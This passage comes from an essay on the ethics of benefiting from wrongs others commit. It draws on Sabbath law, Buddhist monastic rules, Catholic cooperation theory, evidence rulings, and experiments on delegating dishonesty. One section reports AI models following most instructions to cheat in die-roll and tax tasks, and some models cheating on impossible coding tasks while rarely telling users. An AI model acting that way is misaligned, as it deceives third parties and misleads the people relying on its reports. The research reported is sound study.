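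The kind of benefit matters as well. A Jew need not stop a non-Jew who volunteers to put out a house fire, but he may not use a lamp that a non-Jew volunteers to light. Mishnah Yomit's *Melacha Performed by a Nochri* reports medieval commentators' explanation that the Jew enjoys the light itself, whereas putting out the fire only prevents further damage. Peninei Halakha's *Making Use of a Melakha Performed on Shabbat for a Jew* applies a similar idea to a dim room in which a non-Jew turns on a second light. The people there may keep eating and washing up, which they could already see to do, but they may not start reading. A mill owner uses the yarn she buys as directly as a reader uses the lamp, even if she is near bankruptcy and buys it to prevent a loss.

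When a non-Jew has done work for a Jew on the Sabbath, the Jew must wait after the Sabbath ends for as long as the work would have taken before benefiting from it. Maimonides explained that nobody would then ask for such work, because asking would gain them nothing. Under an equivalent rule, the mill owner would pay a charge equal to everything she saves on the yarn, so she could still weave it but would have no reason to order it.

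According to Peninei Halakha's *Benefiting from a Melakha That a Non-Jew Performed for Himself*, there is no waiting period for fruit that a non-Jew picked for himself on the Sabbath. Authorities disagree about bread he baked that day, partly because a Jew who enjoys it might ask for some the next week. A Jew who forgot to take the bulb out of the refrigerator may suggest that a non-Jew help himself to food from it, even though opening the door will turn on the light.

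### Meat and the monk's bowl

Buddhist monks may not kill animals, but they live on food that lay people give them, which may include meat. In an early collection of monastic rules, a general named Siha sends a man to find meat that is already for sale and serves it to the Buddha. Members of a rival order, the Jains, go through the town complaining that Siha killed a large animal for the Buddha, who knew this and ate the meat anyway. The Buddha then rules that monks may eat meat unless they have seen, heard or suspected that somebody killed the animal for them.

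In a discourse to the physician Jivaka, the Buddha says that a donor who has an animal killed for a monk does wrong several times over, beginning when he tells someone to fetch it. A donor therefore could not avoid the ban on killing by ordering someone else to do it. But the Buddha also rejected his cousin Devadatta's proposal that monks give up meat and fish altogether.

A monk who takes a spoonful from a family's pot pays nothing for it and probably doesn't affect how many animals the butcher kills. A monastery that receives meat every morning might well affect the number, even if nobody kills an animal for a particular monk. The Lankavatara Sutra, a scripture of the later Mahayana tradition, objects more generally that butchers kill for money, so if nobody ate meat, nobody would kill animals to sell it. The sutra condemns the person who pays along with the person who kills, and it rejects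 the idea that meat can be pure because the eater did not ask for it. Monks in China are traditionally vegetarian, while many in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia still follow the older rule, which allows meat from animals that were not killed for them.

The sutra's argument is about meat-eaters as a group, so it doesn't prove that each of them makes a difference, but it exposes a weakness in the older rule, under which a monk need only consider whom the animal was killed for. The mill owner has less of an excuse than a monk, since she chooses and pays for what she gets. She is more like Siha, who bought meat that was already for sale, and the Buddha ate the meal Siha served.

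### Helping with a wrong and using its results

Catholic theologians have written mostly about people who help with a wrong. Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, traces their categories to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop. Formal cooperation means helping while intending the wrong, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it is never permissible. Material cooperation means helping while foreseeing the wrong without intending it. Whether that is permissible depends on how closely the help overlaps with the wrong, whether the wrongdoer could manage without it, how grave the wrong is and what the helper would lose by refusing. Theologians also consider "scandal", the risk of leading onlookers to do wrong.

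Material cooperation can be wrong even when refusing would save nobody. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant may carry a ladder or open a window to help his master commit a rape. The servant probably wanted only to keep his job, and the master might have gone ahead without him. Kaveny takes the ruling to mean that the servant's acts overlapped too much with the crime.

She thinks these categories work badly for deciding whether to use the results of a wrong that someone else has decided to commit. She calls such use appropriation. One of her examples is a woman in a discount store who has reason to believe that a dress is cheap because its maker exploits poor children.

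People who appropriate a wrong may count on it without intending it. Kaveny imagines an undertaker in Al Capone's Chicago who opens his office near the mob's headquarters. He profits from murders he predicts, but he can't intend them, because he has no influence over whether they happen. A contract can change this. Kaveny says that researchers who sign a contract with an abortion provider for a fixed number of fetal remains each year might intend at least that many abortions. A mill owner who signs a yearly contract for yarn that only forced labour can produce at the agreed price might likewise intend the forced labour.

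Kaveny holds that people who appropriate a wrong contribute nothing to it. That is true of a doctor who uses data from Nazi experiments, but hardly of the woman who buys the dress, since her money helps pay for the next one. Her purchase seems closer to another of Kaveny's cases, in which a man steals rare medicine for his sick wife. If the wife takes the medicine, she uses the results of one theft and encourages another, so Kaveny would examine her choice as both appropriation and cooperation. Buying yarn from the locked mill should be examined in both ways too.

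Kaveny's counterpart to formal cooperation is ratification, which she also rules out completely. Someone ratifies a wrong when she uses its results as if the act were her own, something she would have done herself given the chance or the need. Kaveny compares this to "using someone else to do the dirty work". A neo-Nazi who used the experimental data would be ratifying the experiments. An owner who would happily lock her own doors if the law allowed it ratifies what her supplier does. Rabin's rule-follower, who sees morality as an obstacle between her and the grapes, comes close to doing the same.

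Other users still put their characters at risk. Kaveny describes two dangers. One is "seepage", in which the user gradually comes to see the wrong as the wrongdoer does, and the other is self-deception about her own motives. Kaveny gives the example of a wounded soldier who reaches safety by following a sergeant who breaks the laws of war to clear a path. If the sergeant began to have moral doubts halfway, the soldier would find it almost impossible to encourage him to follow his conscience. The mill owner would be in the same position if her supplier considered unlocking its doors, because her business now depends on forced labour, however sincerely she may oppose it.

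Kaveny finds it extremely difficult to justify using the Nazi data, even though the regime is long gone, because the data are exactly what the experimenters were after and modern researchers want them for some of the same purposes. Tissue from aborted fetuses is different because it is an unwanted by-product and could also come from miscarriages. But abortion continues, and researchers who rely on a steady supply may lose their will to oppose it. Kaveny gives no final verdict, since she sets aside how much good the research might do. On her criteria, the yarn looks bad in both respects, because it is what the forced labour is meant to produce and the supply is continuing.

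In December 2020, the Vatican's doctrinal office ruled on a related case, whether Catholics could take Covid-19 vaccines that had been developed or tested with cell lines grown from fetuses aborted decades earlier. It said they could if no ethically irreproachable vaccine was available, because taking them was only remotely connected with the abortions and the danger from the disease was grave. It added that taking one did not imply approval of abortion, and it urged drug companies and governments to provide alternatives.

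The office called the patient's part "passive material cooperation", but nobody can help with an abortion by being vaccinated decades after it, so Kaveny's term fits better. In 2008 the office had been stricter with scientists. It said that a researcher could not justify using such material merely by staying independent of the people who performed the abortion, because someone who condemns an injustice but accepts its products for his own work contradicts himself. It also held that people who choose which cell lines a laboratory uses bear more responsibility than people with no say. The mill owner chooses her own yarn, so she is more like the head of a laboratory than like a patient.

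### Stolen goods

Courts can punish someone who knowingly buys a stolen watch without a theory of appropriation. In England, handling stolen goods carries a maximum sentence of fourteen years, twice the maximum for theft. A thief who steals many watches needs buyers for them, so a professional receiver may keep many thieves in business. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate of the 1790s, endorsed an old saying that without receivers there would be no thieves. The Lankavatara Sutra makes much the same point about meat, saying that if nobody ate it, nobody would kill animals for it.

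In England, a buyer of stolen goods can be convicted even if she didn't ask for the theft, but only if she knew or believed that the goods were stolen. Suspicion isn't enough, although it is enough to stop a monk from eating meat. An innocent buyer commits no crime but usually has to give the goods back, because the thief didn't own them and so couldn't transfer ownership. Until 1995, English law made an exception for people who bought in good faith at an established open market, which made buying there safer but made it harder for victims of theft to recover their property.

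These laws protect owners, so they would do little for the spinners, who don't own the yarn. A buyer who knows how it was spun knows about as much as a receiver of stolen goods, and she may encourage the wrong just as much. But the locked mill can legally sell her the yarn unless another law forbids it.

### Evidence from illegal searches

In 1914 the US Supreme Court barred federal courts from using evidence that federal officers had seized illegally. The ban did not cover evidence from state police, so federal prosecutors could use what state officers found in illegal searches, as long as federal officers had not taken part.

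The Court soon had to decide what counted as taking part. In *Gambino v. United States* (1927), New York state troopers had stopped a car near the Canadian border, searched it illegally and found liquor. No federal officer had asked them to, but New York had repealed its own prohibition law, so they could only have been enforcing the federal one. The Court threw the evidence out because the troopers had acted solely on behalf of the United States. Shmuel reasoned similarly about the lamp, inferring from the circumstances whom the act was for.

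The doctrine got its name from *Lustig v. United States* (1949). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a search counts as federal if a federal official "had a hand in it", but not if state officers hand over the evidence "on a silver platter". In *Lustig*, a Secret Service agent had joined local police in a hotel room before they finished searching it, so the Court excluded the evidence.

The Court abandoned the doctrine in *Elkins v. United States* (1960), by five votes to four. Oregon police had found recordings in a search that state courts later held illegal, and federal prosecutors wanted to use them in a wiretapping case. Justice Potter Stewart gave several reasons for rejecting the doctrine. The Court had by then recognized that the Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by state officers too, and the victim suffers the same invasion whether a state or federal officer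 carries it out. The old rule also gave federal officers a reason to stay out of searches and quietly encourage state police to break the law. Finally, judges who accepted such evidence would become accomplices in violating the Constitution they had sworn to uphold.

*Elkins* left in place an older rule that lets the government use evidence obtained by private wrongdoers. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), company representatives had forced open a former manager's safe and desk, and his papers ended up with the Department of Justice. The Court let the government use them because no official had taken part in the theft. That is still broadly the law in the United States, as long as the private searcher was not acting for the government. The victim's loss is the same as in *Elkins*, so the difference must lie in whose conduct the constitutional rule is meant to control.

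### Information obtained by torture

British judges faced a more extreme case in *A v Home Secretary (No 2)* (2005). The government was holding foreign terrorism suspects without trial, though they could appeal to a special commission. The Home Secretary argued that the commission could consider statements that foreign officials might have obtained by torture, as long as British officials had neither arranged the torture nor connived at it. The Court of Appeal agreed.

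Seven judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that decision. They held that no British court may admit evidence obtained by torture, whoever did the torturing and wherever it took place. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the rule protects the integrity of the courts and the honour of the law, so it must cover torture anywhere. He also considered whether its purpose was to discipline torturers by denying them any advantage, but thought British courts could hardly hope to discipline the agents of foreign states. His ruling therefore did not depend on whether it would prevent any torture.

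The judges ruled four to three that the commission should exclude a statement of uncertain origin only if it found that the statement probably came from torture. The minority would have excluded any statement where there was a real risk of this, because suspects who could not see the secret evidence against them had little chance of learning how it was obtained. Under the majority's test, a government can use more of the evidence its allies send if it asks few questions about how they got it.

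The ruling also left ministers and police free to use information from torture outside court to find a bomb, or even to decide whom to search, arrest or detain. Lord Nicholls thought nobody could expect a government to ignore information that might save its citizens' lives. So the same statement could justify an arrest but could not be used in court to justify keeping the suspect locked up. The distinction makes sense if the rule exists to protect the courts, but it gives foreign interrogators little reason to stop, because their information remains useful to the British government.

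### Data that would otherwise need a warrant

American police face a similar choice when they want to know where someone has been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of a customer's movements. But data brokers gather comparable records from phone apps and online advertising and sell them. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* lists the border and immigration agencies among the buyers. Nott's *The Constitution for Sale* reports that in March 2026 the director of the FBI, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the bureau had resumed buying data in bulk.

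The agencies argue that Carpenter concerned data the government compels a company to disclose, whereas brokers sell their data willingly. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, reports that some officials have concluded that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does regulate these purchases, but most have decided that buying is a valid way around it. *End-Running Warrants* adds that the purchases did not violate existing statutes. Legal scholars disagree. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, argues that buying location data violates Carpenter, while Kerr (2021), in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, concludes that the government may buy it without a warrant.

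The agencies' argument became weaker on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify people whose phones had been near the bank. The Court held that this was a search, even though the data covered only a short period and Google already had it, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, point out that, in the Court's view, people do not share their movements with the world just by using a phone in ordinary ways. They think it makes little sense for that protection to disappear because the government paid for the data.

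But Chatrie, like Carpenter, was about compelled disclosure, and Resch finds no court that has ruled directly on purchases of data. Laperruque and Ringrose expect agencies to keep making other arguments, such as the immigration service's claim that it buys data linked to advertising codes and not to phone numbers. They also doubt the courts will settle the matter soon. Agencies keep the purchases secret, so the people they track rarely know there is anything to challenge, and the warrant in Chatrie was more than seven years old when the Court ruled.

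Laperruque compares buying the data to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key to a tenant's home. The comparison works only if phone users keep some right over data that a broker holds, as tenants do over their homes. Chatrie supports such a right for records held by Google, but the Court has not yet extended it to data held by brokers.

The data agencies buy differ from stolen goods because a broker may have collected them legally. The law restricts the government from collecting them without a warrant, just as the Sabbath laws restrict the Jew and not his neighbour. It also helps the agencies' case that one copy of a database, like a lamp, can serve a hundred customers, and that advertisers would pay for much of it anyway. But Venntel, a broker that Resch describes as a primary supplier to federal agencies, looks more like a neighbour who lights lamps for a particular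 household, and the money agencies spend gives such firms a reason to collect more.

Legislators can close the loophole without waiting for the courts. In 2025 Montana became the first state to do so, according to the digital rights group EFF. Its government may no longer buy precise location data and many other kinds of sensitive information, though police can still get a warrant for them. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a similar federal ban in 2024, as POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* notes, but it did not become law. A later bill would ban purchases by federal law enforcement and extend for four years Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

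Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 without any such deal, although Resch explains that surveillance already approved under it may continue until about March 2027. Baratta (2026) reported in November, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, that some supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it through a defence bill before the arrival of a new Congress more likely to demand reforms.

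Until a court or Congress acts, the agencies largely make their own rules. The intelligence agencies have a published framework for buying data, and in September 2026 they issued their first report on what they buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose its purchases too.

### Where the rulings agree and differ

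| Case | Did the user ask for the act? | Does use encourage more of it? | Who decides? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp a non-Jew lit for himself | No | No | Rabbis, who also need light | Allowed |
| Lamp a non-Jew lit for a Jew | Not necessarily | Probably | Rabbis, who also need light | Forbidden |
| Meat in the monk's bowl, early rule | No | Perhaps slightly | The Buddha, who also ate alms | Allowed |
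| Meat in the Lankavatara Sutra | No | Yes | Religious teachers | Forbidden |
| Vaccines linked to past abortions | No | Probably little | Vatican office | Allowed if needed |
| Stolen goods | Not necessarily | Yes | Legislators and judges | A crime if the buyer knows |
| Illegal state searches, after Elkins | No | Yes | Judges | Excluded from court |
| Foreign torture, in court | No | Probably little | Judges | Excluded |
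| Foreign torture, outside court | No | Possibly | Ministers, within limits set by judges | Allowed |
| Location data from brokers | Usually not | Probably | Mostly the agencies that buy it | Purchases continue |

None of these authorities lets people avoid a ban by ordering the forbidden act from someone else. Even the Court of Appeal, which would have admitted evidence from foreign torture, would have excluded it if British officials had arranged the torture. Several authorities also treated an act done for the user's benefit as if the user had ordered it, even though federal officials had not instructed the troopers in Gambino and the neighbour may light the lamp for the Jew out of kindness.

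The authorities disagree more about acts that were not done specifically for the user. Many of the stricter rulings rest on the worry that using the results will lead to more such acts. That was one of Stewart's reasons in Elkins, and it is why Maimonides treated grass differently from a lamp. Lord Hoffmann, however, wanted to protect the courts, much as the rabbis wanted to protect the Sabbath. He would have excluded the evidence even if no foreign torturer ever heard of the ruling.

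We might suspect that users who make their own rules will be lenient with themselves, and the American agencies fit that pattern well. The judges in Elkins and the torture case were stricter, but they were not the ones hoping to use the evidence. Religious leaders fit the pattern less clearly. Gamaliel used the plank and the Buddha ate the meat, but Shmuel turned away from a lamp when he could easily have gone on enjoying its light. Agencies that buy in secret also avoid the public complaints that led the Buddha to make his rule. These are only a few well-known cases, so they can't establish how users behave in general.

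The rulings cannot establish what is morally right. The early Buddhist rule permits some meat that the Lankavatara Sutra forbids, and the US Supreme Court reversed itself on the silver platter doctrine by a single vote. In both Elkins and the torture case, the judges decided only what evidence a court may hear, not whether anyone may benefit from an illegal search or from torture. The shared hostility to commissioning may reflect a real moral difference between commissioning a wrong and buying its products off the shelf. But authorities might well ban commissioning even if the two were equally bad, because such a ban is easy to state and barely inconveniences most buyers, who can find much of what they want already on sale.

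These rulings give the mill owner some support for buying a single bale of yarn already at the market, but much less for signing a yearly contract.

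## What experiments show about delegating wrongs

Maimonides worried that people who asked others to do Sabbath work might end up doing it themselves. Economists and psychologists have tested similar predictions. In most of their experiments, a participant can earn a little money by being selfish or dishonest. She can do this herself or leave it to a delegate (a person or machine that acts for her).

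### Hiring someone who shares less

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Many players give something. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had some players divide the money themselves, round after round, while others hired delegates to divide it for them. Recipients got significantly less when delegates decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

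A player could get selfish decisions without asking for them by staying with a delegate who gave little away, just as the mill owner can keep buying the cheapest yarn without mentioning locks. The delegates had no direct reason to favour the players who hired them, but those who were too generous could lose clients.

Delegation doesn't always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), players chose whether to divide the money themselves or pass the decision to somebody else. Those who kept the decision gave less than the delegates did, perhaps because the most selfish players saw no need for a go-between. Competition for clients may therefore explain much of what Hamman and colleagues found, and suppliers in a yarn market also compete for clients.

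Keeping money that an experimenter has just handed out is mildly selfish, but few people would call it forbidden. Lying for money is closer to a forbidden act.

### Lies told by someone else

In *Avoiding lying* (Erat 2013), participants could mislead a stranger for money or leave it to a delegate. Roughly 30% delegated. Participants were more likely to delegate when the lie would hurt the stranger more, but they were no more likely to tell the truth. The stranger never learned who had sent the message, so participants were probably protecting their self-image rather than their reputation.

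Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Lying through others*, designed experiments to isolate one explanation for why people delegate lies, that they mind a lie less when somebody else delivers it, from others, such as wanting to avoid a decision. Participants were more willing to lie through a delegate than directly. Acting with a partner seems to have a similar effect. In Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), *Partners in Crime*, two people sending a message together were willing to behave more antisocially, which the title attributes to diffusion of responsibility.

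Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016), in *Do I care if others lie?*, asked who delegates. They divided 204 people in Jena, Germany, into groups of two senders and one receiver. The senders knew which of five boxes held prizes, and the receiver had to open one on a sender's advice. In some rounds everyone's prize was in the same box. In others, one box held 80 points (€8) for each sender and a different box held 40 points (€4) for the receiver. Each sender wrote a message and chose whether to send it or have the other sender's message sent instead. The computer then picked one sender and carried out her choice.

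When the prizes were in different boxes, 79% of messages were lies. In that case 31% of senders delegated, compared with 10% when everyone's prize was in the same box. Among senders who had written a truthful message, 47% delegated, compared with 27% of those who had written a lie. Delegating made financial sense for the truthful senders. If the receiver followed the advice, a truthful message earned its sender nothing, while handing over to a colleague who had a 79% chance of lying was worth about 63 points, assuming that the lies pointed to the senders' own prize.

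These truthful senders closely resemble the mill owner, since they would not tell the lie but arranged things so that they would probably profit from one. But their honesty was unlikely to reduce their earnings, because a delegator's own message reached the receiver only if the computer picked the other sender and that sender had also delegated. The chance of this was about 15%. Some of them might have lied if they had to send the message themselves.

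Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), found a similar result using a different method. Participants had $10 to divide with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code. About 35% used ChatGPT, even though it made the task much longer. They gave significantly less than those who didn't, although people who usually care more about others were more likely to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman compared ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible helper from the effect of distance.

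If scrupulous people are the most likely to pay for a go-between, a supplier willing to do the forbidden act has customers because of their scruples. That supports the first half of the outsourcing proposal. It also fits Rabin's rule-follower, who looks for a way around her constraint, better than it fits Nozick's agent.

### Telling a machine to cheat

In the largest recent study of delegated dishonesty, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls. Each roll paid as many cents as the number reported, so an honest reporter could expect 35 cents, and someone who always reported a 6 got 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest delegated the reports to a machine, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports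 to train it on, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Approximate share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose example reports for training | 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

Participants were assigned to methods at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with. Most of the people who turned the dial towards profit would probably have reported their own rolls truthfully. Köbis and colleagues had expected more cheating with the vaguer methods, because these let people ask for a dishonest result without saying how to get it. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules for the machine. Those participants had to spell out every false report, as if the owner had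 explicitly told the supplier to lock its doors, yet they still cheated more than people who reported their own rolls.

The dial is more like her announcement that she will buy any amount of yarn at 3, where she names a result and leaves the method to others. The results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, which suggests that people weren't turning it simply because it was marked with profit.

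In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method was on offer, and they were about as dishonest as the delegators in the first study. People behaved worse when they used the vaguer methods but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, were no more likely to delegate when offered them.

Another 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human delegate and for an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and such requests were about as common for the human as for the AI. In a later version where participants reported income for tax, one bluntly wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income," according to Scientific American. In the die-roll task, another told the machine to do what it thought right but added that they would not be too sad to earn a bit more.

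In the tax version, a 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so under-declaring took money from the charity. On average, participants told machines to declare 83% of their income and human delegates to declare 85%. The gap is small, but in a real tax system it would noticeably reduce revenue.

Human and machine delegates differed much more in how they responded to the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people as delegates for the die-roll task and paid them more if they complied. Across the two tasks, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The AI models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95% of such instructions for the die rolls and 60% for the taxes. Giving people the instructions meant for machines, and machines those meant for people, made little difference. The most effective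 remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the participant's message. A general reminder about honesty worked less well.

Those models are now old, and newer ones differ sharply from one another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a test on coding tasks that could not be completed honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while three other models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of those cases. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so the test didn't measure how often they would obey such a request. But the results make it risky to assume that machines in general will readily do wrong on someone's behalf.

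Human refusals matter to the proposal because outsourcing works only if somebody will do the act. An owner whose suppliers have scruples gains little by ordering from them, but she can look for a supplier that has none. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose delegates based on the delegates' past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest delegates, human or machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Choosing a delegate by its record requires no instructions, and a low price for yarn can serve as a record.

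After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, however, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The task was dull and worth a few cents, so this preference may not hold for someone who needs cheap yarn to stay in business.

People may also want to hand a decision to a machine when they gain no money by doing so. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A for seven children. Participants could delegate the choice without affecting their own pay. Of 800 mostly student participants, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was another person. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 28% and 18%.

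Delegators rated their own responsibility about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and lower still if the delegate was an AI. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated its moral ability slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech think people adjust their beliefs to justify handing over the decision. An owner might likewise find reasons to think well of her supplier once she depends on it. But both donations did good, so no participant was delegating a wrong.

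### Whether onlookers blame the delegator less

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012) describes a game with four players. The first could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. She could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the other two could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unequal split, the second player received most of the punishment. First players delegated more often when they could be punished, so avoiding blame was evidently one of their reasons.

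Some of that leniency may have been fair, because the first player left the second free to choose the equal split. But she had good reason to expect that he wouldn't, since he gained as much from the unequal split as she did.

Coffman's experiment in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) removed much of this excuse. Third parties could punish a player for keeping money from a poorer one. They punished less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even if the intermediary was completely passive, and even if using one left the poorest player with less. Kandul and Kirchkamp mention a bribery experiment by Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2014) in which intermediaries made corruption easier by breaking the direct link between the two sides, without making anyone less responsible for the result.

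Coffman also found that people gave donors less credit when an intermediary was more noticeable. Few of us believe that money does less good because a charity passes it on. If an intermediary can make people undervalue a gift, it can also make them underrate a wrong, so the lighter punishment is poor evidence that the delegator is less responsible.

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia et al., 2009) tested this more directly. Participants read about a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill and made very little on it. In one version the company raised the price to $9. In another it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, but people who compared the two judged it more harshly for selling the rights, presumably because patients ended up paying more.

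Further experiments in the same paper suggest that people who reflect care whether an act is indirect only as a sign that the person behind it knew less or had less control. Knowledge and control also matter in Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity. A mill owner who knows how the yarn is spun and buys 40% of it has plenty of both. Her customers see only her own mill, with its paid weavers and open doors, so they are like the participants who read only one version of the case. They might change their minds if they read about her mill and the locked mill side by side in a newspaper.

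People who delegate to an AI may be blamed more than they expect. Hüholt and Szech's participants felt less responsible after passing a decision to an AI. But in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers judging a team that had caused a morally bad outcome held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person.

These experiments all measure what observers think or how much they will pay to punish. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing he arranges. This is a claim about what Stringer deserves, and he would deserve as much blame even if no one in town noticed his part in it.

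### Buying and selling harm

An owner who buys yarn at a market doesn't give instructions or appoint a delegate. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) studied whether trading itself affects scruples, using laboratory mice that would be gassed unless the experiment saved them. Asked to choose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse, 46% of participants took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to divide 20 euros, and if they made a deal, the seller's mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were.

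Sellers in the larger market could tell themselves that if they refused, the buyer would go to another seller and another mouse would die. Sellers bargaining with a single buyer didn't have this excuse, yet they were almost as willing to trade. So the excuse can't explain most of the gap between the markets and the individual choice.

Critics objected that people deciding alone chose once, while traders had repeated opportunities to make a deal. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments that separated repetition from trade, and found that repeated decisions can weaken restraint without any market. We therefore can't tell from Falk and Szech's figures how much of the change came from trading. This is only partly reassuring for the mill owner, because she has to buy yarn every month and so faces repeated decisions too.

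Buyers behaved better in the laboratory market described in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), where firms could make a product cheaply and harm a bystander, or spend more and avoid the harm. In Switzerland, many consumers kept paying extra for the harmless product, and many firms kept making it. This generally continued when more sellers competed and when consumers knew less about the products, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's view that competition alone need not make conduct worse.

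But consumers in these markets showed less concern for the bystander than people who made a comparable choice outside a market. The study also found that participants in Switzerland and China showed similar concern for others when choosing outside the market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. The same degree of concern can evidently lead to different purchases, perhaps because people have different ideas of what a buyer is responsible for.

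### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers argue about whether a purchase can be wrong if it makes no difference. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir tested whether people use "it makes no difference" as an excuse. Participants could take a selfish action, and in some cases another participant could take it if they refused. This possible replacement made participants more likely to take the action only when no social norm clearly condemned it.

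The mill owner's choice then depends on which norm applies. If her town condemns locking up spinners but has no settled opinion about buying yarn, she would probably refuse to lock her own doors even if a rival was sure to lock up the same spinners. But she could easily persuade herself to buy their yarn because another mill would buy it anyway. Commissioning is different, since religions and courts have long treated ordering a forbidden act much like doing it. The excuse that someone else would buy the goods anyway should be most tempting when they are already made, which is also when it is most likely to be true.

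A firm norm against buying could stop buyers from using the excuse that they make no difference, even when it is true. They would then lose some of what they hoped to regain, though they would lose less if their rivals also followed the norm.

### Whether outsourcing weakens the scruple

If buying tainted yarn gradually made the owner willing to lock her own doors, outsourcing would completely close the competitive gap with her rival, but only by making her as unconstrained as the rival.

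The die-roll results are weaker evidence than they may seem that outsourcing a wrong weakens people's scruples against it. People who would not have lied themselves let a machine do it, but their scruples may not have covered delegated lying even before the experiment. To show that outsourcing weakens scruples, an experiment would have to find that people become more willing to commit a wrong themselves after outsourcing it.

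Kandul and Kirchkamp came closest to checking for such an after-effect. After each round of messages, senders could share their earnings with a different stranger. The researchers expected delegators to give less than people who had lied directly, because delegators would have eased their consciences by delegating. But in rounds where the prizes were in different boxes, delegators gave about 5 points more, out of 80, than senders who had not delegated. Kandul and Kirchkamp suggest that people who find lying painful both delegate and try to make amends, while people who don't mind lying do neither.

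This counts somewhat against erosion, since a person whose conscience no longer troubled her would have no reason to make amends. But senders chose whether to delegate, and those who did may have been more generous from the start. Comparing each sender with herself in other rounds gave a similar but very uncertain estimate. Giving money to a stranger is also different from refusing to lie, and a gift may ease a sender's guilt enough for her to delegate again. A better test would randomly assign people to delegate or not and then, some weeks later, give everyone the chance to do the forbidden act directly.

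The evidence on repetition is more worrying for a regular buyer. If making the same choice several times in an afternoon can wear down restraint, years of monthly orders might do so too. Or they might only make her used to buying, and leave her as unwilling as ever to lock anyone in herself. Laboratory sessions are too short to distinguish these effects; Kandul and Kirchkamp's lasted about 50 minutes.

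Because the stakes were small, these experiments could overstate or understate people's willingness to do wrong or delegate it. People may cheat casually for 25 cents when no one seems to suffer, and take much more care over forced labour. But nobody in the experiments stood to lose a business or had to face weavers whose jobs depended on the next order. Nor did anyone come to rely on a delegate as Kaveny's wounded soldier relied on the sergeant. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect people to outsource some of what they won't do themselves, but only weak reason to expect them to do it themselves later.

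The experiments also suggest that spelling out a wrong before delegating it could serve as a precaution. Participants were far more honest when they had to write out each false report than when they could turn a dial towards profit. An owner who made herself write "spun by locked-in workers" on every order would probably place fewer orders.

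## What happens in markets when buyers accept or refuse tainted goods

Fewer orders help the spinners only if the locked mill then locks up fewer of them. Experiments can't test whether this happens, because the experimenter decides in advance how much harm each choice does, but real markets give some evidence. We have to consider the effects on victims, buyers and suppliers separately, because a boycott can leave buyers much worse off, and even hurt suppliers somewhat, without helping anyone the suppliers mistreat.

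### Slave-grown sugar

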